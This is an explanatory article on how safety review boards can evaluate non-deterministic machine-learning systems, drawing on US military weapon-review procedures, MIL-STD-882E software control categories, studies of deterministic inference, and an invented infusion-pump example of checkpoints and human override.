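# How safety review boards can assess non-deterministic AI systems: deterministic checkpoints, human override and test evidence

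## What a safety review board does

A safety review board is a standing group of specialists, separate from the team that develops a system, that examines the evidence for the system's safety before anyone approves it for use. Armed forces run such boards for weapons, and some AI companies now have bodies with a related task. Board members work mostly from documents: a description of the system, a list of the ways it could do harm, and the analyses and tests the developer offers as evidence that the harm is unlikely or tolerable.

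The procedure developed around hardware and conventional software, where a developer can write down the intended behaviour and a reviewer can trace how the system works. Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from examples, so they come with neither a full specification nor traceable workings. Many are also non-deterministic, meaning they can give different outputs for what a reviewer counts as the same input. Safety engineers have not yet settled how a board can reach a sound judgement on such a system, or what it should ask the developer to provide.

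An accident investigation board starts work after the harm, with wreckage and witnesses as evidence, whereas a safety review board has to judge events that have not happened and may never happen. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and then recommends ways to prevent others, according to the NTSB's *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* (2020). The Department of Energy's *Managing an Accident Investigation Board* (2024) calls for every member to take an active part in identifying and analysing the facts. A research ethics committee also acts in advance, but to protect the people who take part in a study. It might approve a trial of a new medical device on forty volunteers without judging whether hospitals should use the device for the next ten years.

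The project's own quality review is the closest equivalent to a safety review board, since it covers many of the same documents. But its members report to the manager whose schedule a bad result would disrupt. *Independent Safety Review Boards* (Smith, 2015) describes an independent board as one that tries to accommodate a programme's schedule but stays neutral about its demands. This independence is more organisational than financial. In joint reviews by the US armed services, the manager of the programme under review pays for the reviewers' labour and travel.

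### The Navy's board

The US Navy set up its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after fires on two aircraft carriers, the USS Oriskany in October 1966 and the USS Forrestal in July 1967. The Forrestal fire killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft, according to the Naval Safety Command. Smith dates the board to 1967, as does Caro's *Lessons Learned with the Application of MIL-STD-882D* (2005), but the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity's *Weapons Systems and Explosives Safety in a Joint Warfighting Environment* (2005) gives 1968. The same Navy office said carriers prompted the change because the fleet carries its weapons and fuel with it and the crew has nowhere to escape to.

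Caro describes the board's purpose as an independent technical review of whether a programme's safety work is adequate. The board therefore reviews the developer's analysis as much as the weapon, and it depends on what the developer has done and chosen to show. In 2005 its members came from the fleet, the naval air and sea systems commands, the Marine Corps, the bomb disposal service and the Navy's safety and environmental health centres, so it included both people who would handle the weapon and people who knew how designs fail. Specialist panels do some of the work. The Naval Sea Systems Command's *DON Explosives Safety* page lists one panel for software safety and another for fuzes and initiation systems.

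The Navy board's procedure is governed by the instruction NAVSEAINST 8020.6. The Army has a Weapon System Safety Review Board, and the Air Force has a Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and a second board for directed-energy weapons such as lasers. When two or more parts of the US military will use the same weapon, these boards review it together. The Department of Defense manual *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014, last changed October 2018) describes this joint procedure, which runs alongside each service's existing review.

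### One review, in order

A review begins when the programme manager, who runs the weapon's development, writes to the chair of the lead service's board, identifying the system, its software version and the purpose of the review. The board may review a programme several times: around the main design reviews, before tests that involve users, before full production, and after any change that affects safety.

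The programme submits its safety data package at least 45 days before the meeting. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) prescribes the contents. The package describes the physical system, then its operation step by step (for a missile, from storage to target), showing where each safety-critical function occurs. It explains how the developer looked for hazards, summarises the results, and lists any safety requirements the design fails to meet and any findings still open from earlier reviews. Smith advises programmes to concentrate on what is unresolved and warns against delivering a disc of loosely organised files. Focus and organisation matter because the programme nominally gets two hours to present.

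The list of hazards is the core of the package. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. In Caro's account, some element of the design or operation causes the hazard, which can lead to a mishap with an effect such as death or the loss of equipment. For example, a faulty connector might let stray current reach a rocket motor while sailors are loading it. The connector is the cause, the live motor is the hazard, an unintended launch would be the mishap, and deaths on deck would be the effect. Separating hazards from mishaps helps because a hazard can exist for years without a mishap, and a board can act on it in that time.

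The developer then grades each hazard by severity, meaning how bad the worst credible outcome would be, and by probability. The Navy board's matrix of 2005, which Caro reproduced, turned the two grades into a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
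| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The risk level determined who had to sign. An assistant secretary of the Navy accepted a high risk, a programme executive officer (a senior official above the programme manager) accepted a serious one, and the programme manager accepted the rest. In the first column, a hazard that could kill needs an assistant secretary's signature if its probability is "occasional", but only the programme manager's if it is "improbable". Because the severity is the same, the probability estimate decides who must sign, and a developer with thin evidence can keep the decision at a lower level by estimating optimistically. Caro found two further weaknesses in practice. Most programmes adopted the standard matrix without fitting it to their own system, and they needed a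 way to add up the risk from many hazards that could each lead to the same mishap.

The package next lists mitigations, which are changes in design or procedure that remove a hazard or make it less likely or less severe. It shows which mitigations are in place and which are still planned, and gives each hazard's current risk and the developer's target risk. The board can then see how much of the claimed safety depends on mitigations that are still planned.

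After the presentation, the board writes down its findings and recommendations, with its reasons. In a joint meeting, the programme gets a draft the same day, and the chairs sign the final version. The chairs don't have to agree on everything, because the Department of Defense manual requires the joint document to record any position held by only one service's board. The programme manager replies with the actions taken or planned, and the board and the programme track each finding until it is closed.

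### What the board decides and what it only advises

The board decides what its findings are and whether it concurs with the design, an answer the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity described as "concurrence or nonconcurrence". Board members also agree with the review coordinator and the programme's safety lead on when a finding may close.

The board advises on whether to accept the remaining risk but does not make the decision. The programme manager must take each remaining risk to the official with authority to accept it, and for high and serious risks the Department of Defense guide also requires formal concurrence from representatives of the users. Under the manual, if a finding stays unresolved after the chairs have met, each chair sets out the risk and any limits on operation that would follow. The programme manager presents the dispute to the acquisition official, who may still accept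 the risk. The manager then records the restrictions on handling, transport, storage or use, and the boards receive copies.

A joint weapon must go through review before it reaches the field, but the joint manual doesn't require the accepting official to follow the board's advice. The board can still make the disagreement visible, because a named person has to accept a risk that specialists have described in writing. Some bodies in the same system have more authority. The Army's fuze board certifies fuze designs, and the Air Force's munitions board approves live flight tests and certifies munitions as safe for operational use, according to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity.

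A sensible argument for separating review from acceptance is that the official who accepts the risk also knows the consequences of delay and what the troops would have to use instead. A board that made the final decision would come under pressure to weigh those things itself. However, the arrangement works only as well as the evidence. An official can overrule a board that says the evidence is weak, and a board will concur in good faith if its evidence is misleading.

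### A learned model in the procedure

In an invented example, a hospital uses pumps that deliver a drug into a patient's vein at a set infusion rate. It wants to add a machine-learning model that reads the patient's record (weight, laboratory results, other medicines, recent blood pressure) and proposes changes to that rate. The main hazard is an overdose, which happens if the pump runs faster than the patient can tolerate. Its severity is catastrophic because it can kill the patient.

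When a safeguard refuses an action or control is lost, the system enters its safe state, in which the pump runs at a low default rate that a doctor has set for that patient. Switching the pump off would be simpler but could harm a patient who depends on the drug. The default rate also carries some risk, because a patient whose condition worsens may need more of the drug. The doctor who sets the rate judges this risk acceptable for as long as it takes someone to respond.

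A board would have trouble with the description in the hospital's data package. The Department of Defense guide calls for logic diagrams where a system has safety-critical software, and the scheme that Caro presented called for analysis of the code itself for software of the highest risk. The hospital could supply the code that runs the model, but the code would not show why the model proposes six millilitres an hour for one patient and four for another, because that behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical values fixed during training. The board would also have no complete specification to compare the model's behaviour with. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs.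 It gives the example that engineers do not know how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Specifying that a patient is about to deteriorate is no easier. Updates are also difficult to review. For a changed weapon, the joint manual limits the new review to the changed components, those whose safety they affect, and the effect on the whole system. But retraining can alter the model's response to any patient, so the board could not exclude any part of the model from the new review.

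Testing has to provide evidence that would otherwise come partly from specification and code analysis, and tests cover only part of what the system will meet. Mathematical proof can do little to fill this gap for now. The National Academies found that existing formal methods certify robustness only against narrow classes of attack and do not scale to large neural networks. Learned models also tend to make more errors on uncommon cases, which are the least represented in test sets. If the mix of cases changes after deployment, the error rate can rise even though the model has not changed. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then moved to one that treats many military veterans or rural patients. This makes the pump's probability grade less reliable. A developer who rates an overdose "improbable" is relying on test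 patients who may not resemble those on the ward, and that rating determines who has to sign. The Army has met the same problem in its release procedures. Werner (2023), in *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI*, listed continuous learning, configuration management, the certification of training data and the need for new test methods among the challenges that AI poses for releasing equipment to troops.

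A board can respond by asking for evidence from three sources that depend less on understanding the model. The first is a deterministic checkpoint, a fixed rule outside the model that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. For the pump, the rule might refuse any rate above a limit that the doctor has entered. The second is human override, a person's power to refuse, stop, replace or reverse what the system does. A nurse, for example, might be able to reject a proposed rate or return the pump to its default. The third is statistical evidence of how often the model, the checkpoint and the nurse fail in tests that resemble the ward. Each has a history in engineering or in the study of human operators, but the single method that combines them for review boards is assembled from existing practices and is not a published standard. A board that adopted it could cite precedent for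 the separate parts but would have to make its own case that they work together.

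## What "non-deterministic" means to a reviewer

The hospital's board could check the infusion pump model by submitting one patient's record twice and comparing the two proposed rates. If the rates differ, the model is non-deterministic. The difference could have several causes, some much easier to remove than others.

### Where the variation comes from

Some models vary by design. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. A reviewer sees different wording from run to run, and sometimes a different decision. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether four models refused or complied with 876 prompts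 under different random seeds and temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of flips between refusal and compliance rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one. Another language model labelled the responses, so its labelling may have caused some of the flips.

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed, the number from which software generates its random draws, should remove this variation. Customers of commercial services often can't do either. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and commercial service. Eight rejected temperature zero, and four more accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes a similar notice from DeepSeek about its reasoning model. Two identical requests at temperature zero produced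 the same final answer by different derivations.

Rounding is a less obvious source of variation. Computers store the numbers in a neural network to limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The software that runs a model chooses the order based on the graphics processor and how many requests it is handling. When two tokens have almost equal probability, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text builds on that token. A reviewer then sees two outputs that match up to that token and differ afterward. Engineers can remove the effect by fixing the order, though this usually makes the model somewhat slower.

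Training also involves chance, because it normally starts from random values and takes the examples in shuffled order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a common training operation in which the processor may add up results in whatever order its cores finish. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that changing the software version can alter results even with fixed seeds. If the hospital trained its pump model twice on the same records, it could get two models that disagree about a few patients. Freezing one of them ends this variation, but the test results then apply only to the frozen model and show little about what the same training process would produce next time.

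Conventional software can vary as well. In a race condition, two parts of a program run at once and the result depends on which finishes first. If a doctor lowers the pump's dose limit just as the controller reads it, the controller may get the old limit or the new one, depending on a few thousandths of a second. The reviewer sees a fault that appears once in testing and that testers can't reproduce. A programmer can remove the race by making one part wait for the other, but keystrokes, sensor readings and network delays on the ward will still vary from day to day.

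The model may also change, because a supplier replaces it or because it keeps learning in use. Freezing it prevents this, and in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration used the term "locked" for an algorithm that gives the same result whenever it gets the same input. But with a hosted model, the provider controls what runs. Suzuki tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 70 prompts through both of Google's services and found that it reached the same conclusion in all five runs on each of two days. For one or two of the prompts, however, the conclusion changed from the first day to the second, although the model name stayed the same. A board that tested on only one day would have called those conclusions stable.

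### Language models at temperature zero

A reviewer would most expect a model to repeat its answers at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by giving it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but the text that followed depended on which wording the model had used.

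The cause of such differences is disputed. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes them partly to parallel threads that finish in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab rejected this explanation as it applies to running a trained model. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical bits every time. It attributed the differences to server load instead. A server groups requests into batches, and its software adds numbers in a different order for a large batch than for a small one, so one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the service. After the lab's engineers switched to "batch-invariant" routines, which keep the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers the model generated were identical. This matters to a board because an operator can fix how a server handles batches, whereas thread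 timing inside the processor would be much harder to control.

Suzuki isolated the same effect on a single server. He had an open model, Gemma 4 31B, read public documents about blood glucose meters, decide whether they satisfied a stated requirement, and quote the evidence. Eight senders submitted prompts at once. With batch-invariant routines on, all 350 outputs were identical. With them off, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the conclusion varied on 5.

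Hardware and batch size can also change a model's output, even when it always takes the most likely token. Yuan and colleagues ran four models this way in 12 configurations (two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes). With 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the configurations, or about three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, over 90% of the same model's answers diverged, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one point, so much of the divergence was in the working rather than the final answers. Computing with 32-bit numbers cut the share of answers that diverged to 2.2%, but doubled memory use and running time.

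The commercial services in Suzuki's study varied more than his own server did. The table shows, out of 70 prompts, how many had at least one run that differed among five on the same day.

| Model and service | Conclusion | Passages cited | Any part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
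| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra's cited passages differed on 11 prompts through the OpenAI API and on 15 through Azure. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without a separate reasoning stage, so most of the other commercial rows mix random sampling with numerical effects. Its two rows also show that a record naming only the model doesn't identify what a board approved. The zeros are weak evidence because five matching runs rule out only a chance of change above about 45% per run. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline behind the first row, and nobody outside the company has reproduced his results.

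The main objection to removing the numerical variation has been that it slows the system down. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in a server's output when a single request in the batch needed determinism, and suggested that this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports response times per token only 4% to 17% longer than normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal for existing deterministic modes.

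A "deterministic mode" may also not be fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. On one small Gemma model, every configuration produced mismatches. In the worst configuration, the results of generating text step by step matched those of processing the same text in one pass in only 3 of 384 comparisons. A board should therefore ask for repeat tests on the model and settings the hospital will use.

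### Repeatability and predictability

A fair die can give a different result each time it is rolled, but the result is always from one to six, and about 100 of 600 rolls will be sixes. A board could approve a machine that relied on a die because the board could calculate how often a bad run would occur. For example, the chance of three rolls all being sixes is 1 in 216.

By contrast, a frozen network with a fixed seed is repeatable but not predictable. On an unchanged system, it gives the same answer to the same record every time, but nobody knows the answer until someone submits the record. The pump model might propose four millilitres an hour for every test patient of a certain kind, then forty for a new patient whose potassium level lies just outside the range in the training data. It would propose forty again each time that patient's record was resubmitted, so getting the same answer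 on repeated inputs doesn't make the answers to new inputs predictable.

Exact repetition can hide how close a decision was. When Suzuki moved his pipeline to a different type of graphics processor, 30 of 650 conclusions changed, although the model had read identical prompts. Those 30 would have looked stable on either processor alone. Some researchers use disagreement between runs as a sign of uncertainty, and *Stochastic CHAOS* opposes deterministic inference altogether because it considers variability something a model needs. Suzuki responds that an operator can keep the system deterministic and deliberately vary its configuration to look for uncertain cases.

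### Would deterministic inference restore ordinary review?

Making inference (the running of a trained model) deterministic would not necessarily make ordinary review work again, though some regulators have leaned towards thinking it would. A 2025 consultation draft of European rules for medicine manufacturing, which Suzuki cites, would have allowed only models with deterministic output and kept language models out of critical uses. Its drafters have since discussed allowing generative models depending on the risk.

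The argument's premise, that ordinary review needs software that behaves the same way each time, is mostly right. If a test passes on Monday and fails on Tuesday with nothing changed, a board can't tell how much to rely on Monday's pass.

It also assumes that engineers can make a model repeat its output, which they can if they control the hardware. Suzuki's pipeline processed 337 documents and made 776 assessments. It reproduced every assessment byte for byte after interruptions, reordering, a change of machine and a change of day. The result held for one type of graphics processor and one set of software settings. A hospital that rents a model through a commercial service usually can't control either.

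If both premises hold, each test result remains true of that configuration. After an overdose alarm, investigators could submit the patient's record again and see the proposal the nurse saw. If the output varied, they might get a harmless rate and never find the fault. Repeatable results also make debugging easier. An auditor can check that the approved system still produces the result on file, which they couldn't do from a stored copy of the output alone. If a proposal changes after a software update, the hospital knows the update caused it, whereas on a system that varies anyway it would need many runs to tell.

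Replay requires a complete version record. Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's code and trained values, D the deployment (including the serving software and the processors), T the settings that fix the choice of arithmetic routines, and B the state of the batch. Batch invariance means that changing B leaves y the same, so the hospital has to record everything except B. A system that also searches documents needs further entries for text extraction, retrieval and the prompt template. The record may outlast the equipment: European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, and a model of graphics processor may not be available that long. After that, stored outputs are all that remains.

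The argument fails at its last premise, that enough of these facts add up to knowledge of how the system behaves. Suppose a patient's record has 20 entries and each can take 10 values. There are 10²⁰ possible records, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. A conventional program can have just as many inputs, but its reviewer has a specification and readable code. If the code refuses every rate above a limit, a few tests around the limit can represent all the values above it. With the pump model, the reviewer has no such reason to treat one patient's result as typical of the next. Determinism doesn't supply the missing specification either. Qin and colleagues formally define it as producing identical bits from identical prompts and starting conditions under one configuration, and they point out that a system can meet this definition and still produce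 the wrong output.

### Three cases and the Navy's "AI type"

Under the usual definition, whether a system is non-deterministic depends on what the reviewer counts as input. If only the prompt counts, text generation at temperature zero on a shared server is non-deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab observed that the same server is deterministic if the other requests in the batch also count as input. Counting only the prompt is more useful for safety review because the user can't see or choose the other requests.

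The pump controller with the race condition is also non-deterministic, although it contains no learned model and a programmer can find and repair the fault in the code. A frozen image classifier on fixed hardware and settings counts as deterministic because it gives the same label to the same picture every time, but nobody can tell from its code how it will label a new picture. The definition therefore includes a program that established methods can handle and excludes a learned model that they can't.

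Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) proposed a different test in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a study which the Navy's ordnance safety office funded. Their working definition of an "AI type" function doesn't mention randomness. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximated data, such as simulations, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics, and another if they built it from a sample smaller than the whole population it will encounter. One point is enough to require special hazard analysis.

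To apply the test, a reviewer can ask whether another developer could "create a different set of statistics under the same conditions" and how large the actual population is. If the training data already contain every case that will ever occur, the function isn't an AI type, and the developer should consider conventional code instead.

The image classifier scores at least one point because nobody can photograph everything it will see. The language model also scores at least one, and the program with the race condition scores none. These scores help a board judge when code analysis will fall short better than asking whether outputs vary. They are still rough, because a simple dosing formula fitted to 200 trial patients would also score a point, although a reviewer could read the formula and calculate its largest possible dose. The approach was developed on a fictional delivery system in which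 walking robots carried hazardous packages, so it has not been tested on a real weapons programme.

The score also doesn't show whether a function gives the same output for the same input or whether it can change in use, so a board would have to ask about each separately. One of those robots used an image-recognition network and had another function that kept learning as the robot walked. Both would qualify as AI types, but only a frozen network stays the same after approval. The pump model would still be an AI type even if its proposals repeated exactly, because its developers built it from a sample of patients.

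## Grading software by how much control it has

The harm the pump model can do depends on what the hospital connects it to. A bad proposal reaches the patient at once if the model drives the pump directly, but it may have no effect if the model prints a suggestion for a doctor to read the next morning. The US military grades software by how much control it has, and the grade determines how much analysis and testing the developer must do.

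The scheme comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-882E. For most hazards, the standard combines severity with probability, as the Navy board's matrix did. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware, because the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers can calculate a failure rate from thousands of identical valves, but a program usually serves one application and has no such record.

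### The five control categories

A lower number means more control. Categories 2 and 3 each have two versions, one for software that commands equipment and one for software that informs people.

| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls potentially hazardous hardware, with no possibility of planned, safe detection and intervention to prevent a mishap |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately, in a predetermined way, to prevent a mishap |
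| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, with redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition; or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions, with several such mechanisms |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies information that matters to safety |

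Software is in category 2 rather than category 1 if something else can intervene in time. For command software, the main difference between categories 2 and 3 is that a category 2 command takes effect unless something stops it, while a category 3 command has no effect until a person or another system completes it.

One explanatory note appears to contain a drafting error. For category 2 displays, it assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time the operator needs to respond. Taken literally, this means the operator would have no time to spare and might always be too late. The drafters presumably meant the reverse, and a board can avoid the problem by asking the developer how much time is available and how much the operator needs.

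### From category to required work

The standard next combines the control category with the severity of the hazard to produce a software criticality index, in which 1 is the most critical. Catastrophic severity covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
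|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and test tasks that the developer must complete. Software at index 4 needs safety-specific testing. At index 3 the testing must be in-depth, and the developer must also analyse the requirements (what the software has to do) and the architecture (how its parts fit together). Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no effect on safety. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (JS-SSA, 2018), from the armed services' software safety authorities, gives more guidance on the tasks.

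A developer who leaves tasks unfinished must record the software's contribution to risk at a fixed level: high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for someone to accept the risk at that level. The fixed levels remove one weakness of the ordinary risk matrix, because a developer who has skipped the code analysis can't lower the recorded risk by calling an accident "improbable". But the developer can still argue for a less demanding control category, so a board must examine that claim as closely as it would a probability estimate.

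### The argument for lowering control

Nagy, Sivapragasam and their colleague Loren Edwards worked out what the scheme implies for machine learning. If the hazard is catastrophic, software in category 1 or 2 has an index of 1 and needs code analysis, which a trained model probably can't pass. One established technique, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "stop the pump if the rate is above the limit or the line is blocked", testers would show that a high rate stops the pump when the line is clear, and that a blocked line stops it when the rate is low. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, with few such decisions, so full coverage would reveal little about what the network had learned.

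The designer can get the software out of index 1 by reducing either the severity of the hazard or the software's control over it. The hospital might reduce severity by loading the pump with less than a lethal dose, if the treatment allows that. Otherwise, Nagy and colleagues recommend aiming for category 3 by adding conventional hardware or software, or a person, to check the model. They regard this as the lowest level of control possible when the hazard is catastrophic and the software commands hazardous equipment or supplies safety-critical information. This is consistent with the standard's wording, since category 4 covers only "safety-related" information, a term the standard elsewhere reserves for marginal and negligible consequences.

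However, moving to index 2 removes only the code analysis. The developer must still analyse the model's design, and the study leaves open what that analysis would mean when even the developer has limited understanding of the network. The study proposes filling this gap with questions about training data. One set covers corrupted inputs: whether the model needs extra training to handle them, whether the developer can find or create enough examples, and whether those examples represent the corruption well. These questions are sensible, but answering them wouldn't explain how the model reaches its output.

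The fictional robot-delivery system shows where a designer might add a check. Two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way. The robots then walk, using satellite navigation to follow a route from a machine-learning planner. Near the recipient, a switch transfers all navigation to an image-recognition network trained mainly on synthetic pictures of the recipient's profile. Other people in the area may look similar, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The robots also have to arrive together, because the recipient won't wait for a second package and a late robot might give its package to someone else.

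A lock that opened only with the recipient's code would reduce the network's control, because the network could no longer complete a delivery by itself. Having the second robot confirm the recipient's identity would help much less, since its identical network could mistake the same passer-by for the recipient. The study did not measure whether reducing the network's control would prevent wrong deliveries. In 2021 the design had been analysed, but the software was still being built.

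The study's most useful recommendation for a board is that developers justify autonomy in writing. The developer first explains why the function needs machine learning, then documents how the design can or cannot include a human or a conventional check. If it can't, the developer describes the resulting limitations, including the expected success rate, where the training data came from, and whether an outside party will review the data and validate the success rate. The recommendation doesn't specify what would be a good enough reason to leave a check out, though, and the study describes programme managers as under pressure to meet the military requirement. A board would have to set its own threshold before it saw the first justification.

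### The infusion pump, graded twice

Suppose first that the model sets the infusion rate alone and that nothing can detect an overdose in time to prevent harm. The model belongs in category 1, and because the hazard is catastrophic, its index is 1. The hospital would have to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth. It could not complete a useful analysis of the code, so it would have to record a high risk.

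Now suppose the pump refuses any rate above a limit the doctor has entered, and a nurse must confirm each change before it takes effect. If the two safeguards are independent, the model moves to category 3 and index 2. The hospital no longer has to analyse the model's code, and if it leaves required work unfinished, the recorded risk is serious instead of high.

If the model had only the limit, and the limit had time to act, the model would be in category 2 because the limit would have no backup. The table shows that the required work would not change.

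| Arrangement | Category | Index | Required analysis of the model | Risk if unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sets the rate alone | 1 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Independent limit only | 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design, code | High |
| Independent limit and nurse's confirmation | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture, design | Serious |

All three arrangements also require in-depth safety testing.

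The project still needs code analysis with the second safeguard in place. Under the standard, an item added to mitigate a catastrophic hazard can itself be safety-critical, so the software that enforces the limit needs its own control category and tasks. A cautious board might give it an index of 1, but a short program that compares two numbers would meet those requirements much more easily than the model would. The best reason to accept the argument for lowering control is that it moves the strictest analysis from the model, which can't pass it, to a rule that can.

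The new grade also applies only to an overdose. Category 3 requires redundant mechanisms for each hazardous condition, and an upper limit cannot block a dose that is too low, even for a drug that keeps the patient alive. The nurse's confirmation is the only safeguard against that hazard, so the model falls back to category 2 and index 1 for it. The hospital could add a lower limit or accept the stricter grade. A developer who presented one category for the whole model would hide this gap.

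### Whether a safeguard really reduces control

The regrading depends on the limit and the nurse taking control away from the model. The model is the same in each arrangement and will propose a dangerous rate just as often, so it has less control only if something else reliably stops those proposals.

A safeguard may fail because it shares the model's inputs. For example, the hospital might replace the doctor's limit with one that the pump calculates from the patient's record, at 0.1 millilitres an hour for each kilogram of body weight. If a clerk enters 80 kilograms for a child who weighs 8, the calculated limit is 8 millilitres an hour instead of 0.8. The model uses the same wrong weight and proposes 6 millilitres an hour, which the check accepts. The child receives seven and a half times the intended maximum, even though the model and the check both worked as designed. The nurse might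 catch the error by looking at the child, but comparing the proposal with the weight on the screen would not reveal it.

After fifty acceptable proposals in a row, a busy nurse might also confirm the next one without reading it. The design still appears to fit category 3, because the nurse's key press completes each command, but in practice the model is setting the rate. The standard gives boards a reason to be wary of this arrangement, because it ranks procedures and training last among ways to reduce risk, below design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices. It also advises against using them as the only protection when an accident could be catastrophic or critical.

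A defender of the grading scheme could reply that neither arrangement deserves the lower grade. The definitions of categories 2 and 3 both include the word "independent", so developers can't count a check that depends on the same faulty record, and they must show independence before claiming either category. The argument for lowering control still holds if boards enforce that rule.

The reply is sound, but the standard gives boards little help in applying it. Its mandatory definitions don't include "independent" or "control entity". The note on category 3 assumes adequate fault detection, which is a large assumption for a learned model because a crashed processor can trigger an alarm, but a wrong rate from a working model looks like any other rate. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticizes the standard more broadly for providing little definition of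 specific mitigation strategies for different levels of risk.

A board can still ask the hospital to trace where each safeguard gets its information, then enter a false weight and see whether the check blocks the resulting rate. The hospital could also insert dangerous proposals into a simulated shift and count how many the nurses reject. Until the board has these results, it would be safer to grade the model as if the safeguard were absent.

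### The Air Force, the Army and the next revision

Nagy and colleagues would change the design to make the existing tasks more manageable. The Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an advisory to aircraft programmes, also allows for changing the tasks. It uses "complex functions" for software that relies on adaptive and learning algorithms instead of pre-programmed behaviour. These designs typically don't meet some of the Air Force's verification expectations for safety-critical software, so programme offices may need specific architectures and a tailored set of standards and compliance methods. The advisory recommends consulting the Air Force's airworthiness specialists early, but it doesn't specify an architecture or the replacement criteria. Tailoring could produce evidence better suited to learned software, but it could also let each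 programme negotiate an easier test, so a board should ask what replaces each criterion that a programme drops.

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has started to adapt the grading itself. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from 2024, sorted AI systems by the human's role:

| Level | Relationship between human and AI |
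|---|---|
| 1A | AI augments the human |
| 1B | AI assists human decision-making |
| 2A | Human and AI cooperate |
| 2B | Human and AI collaborate |
| 3A | AI decides or acts, and a human can override it |
| 3B | AI decides or acts, and a human cannot override it |

The command expected to handle systems up to level 3A. These levels don't correspond directly to the standard's categories. If a nurse had a stop button but no time to use it, the pump would seem to fit level 3A, yet it could still belong in category 1.

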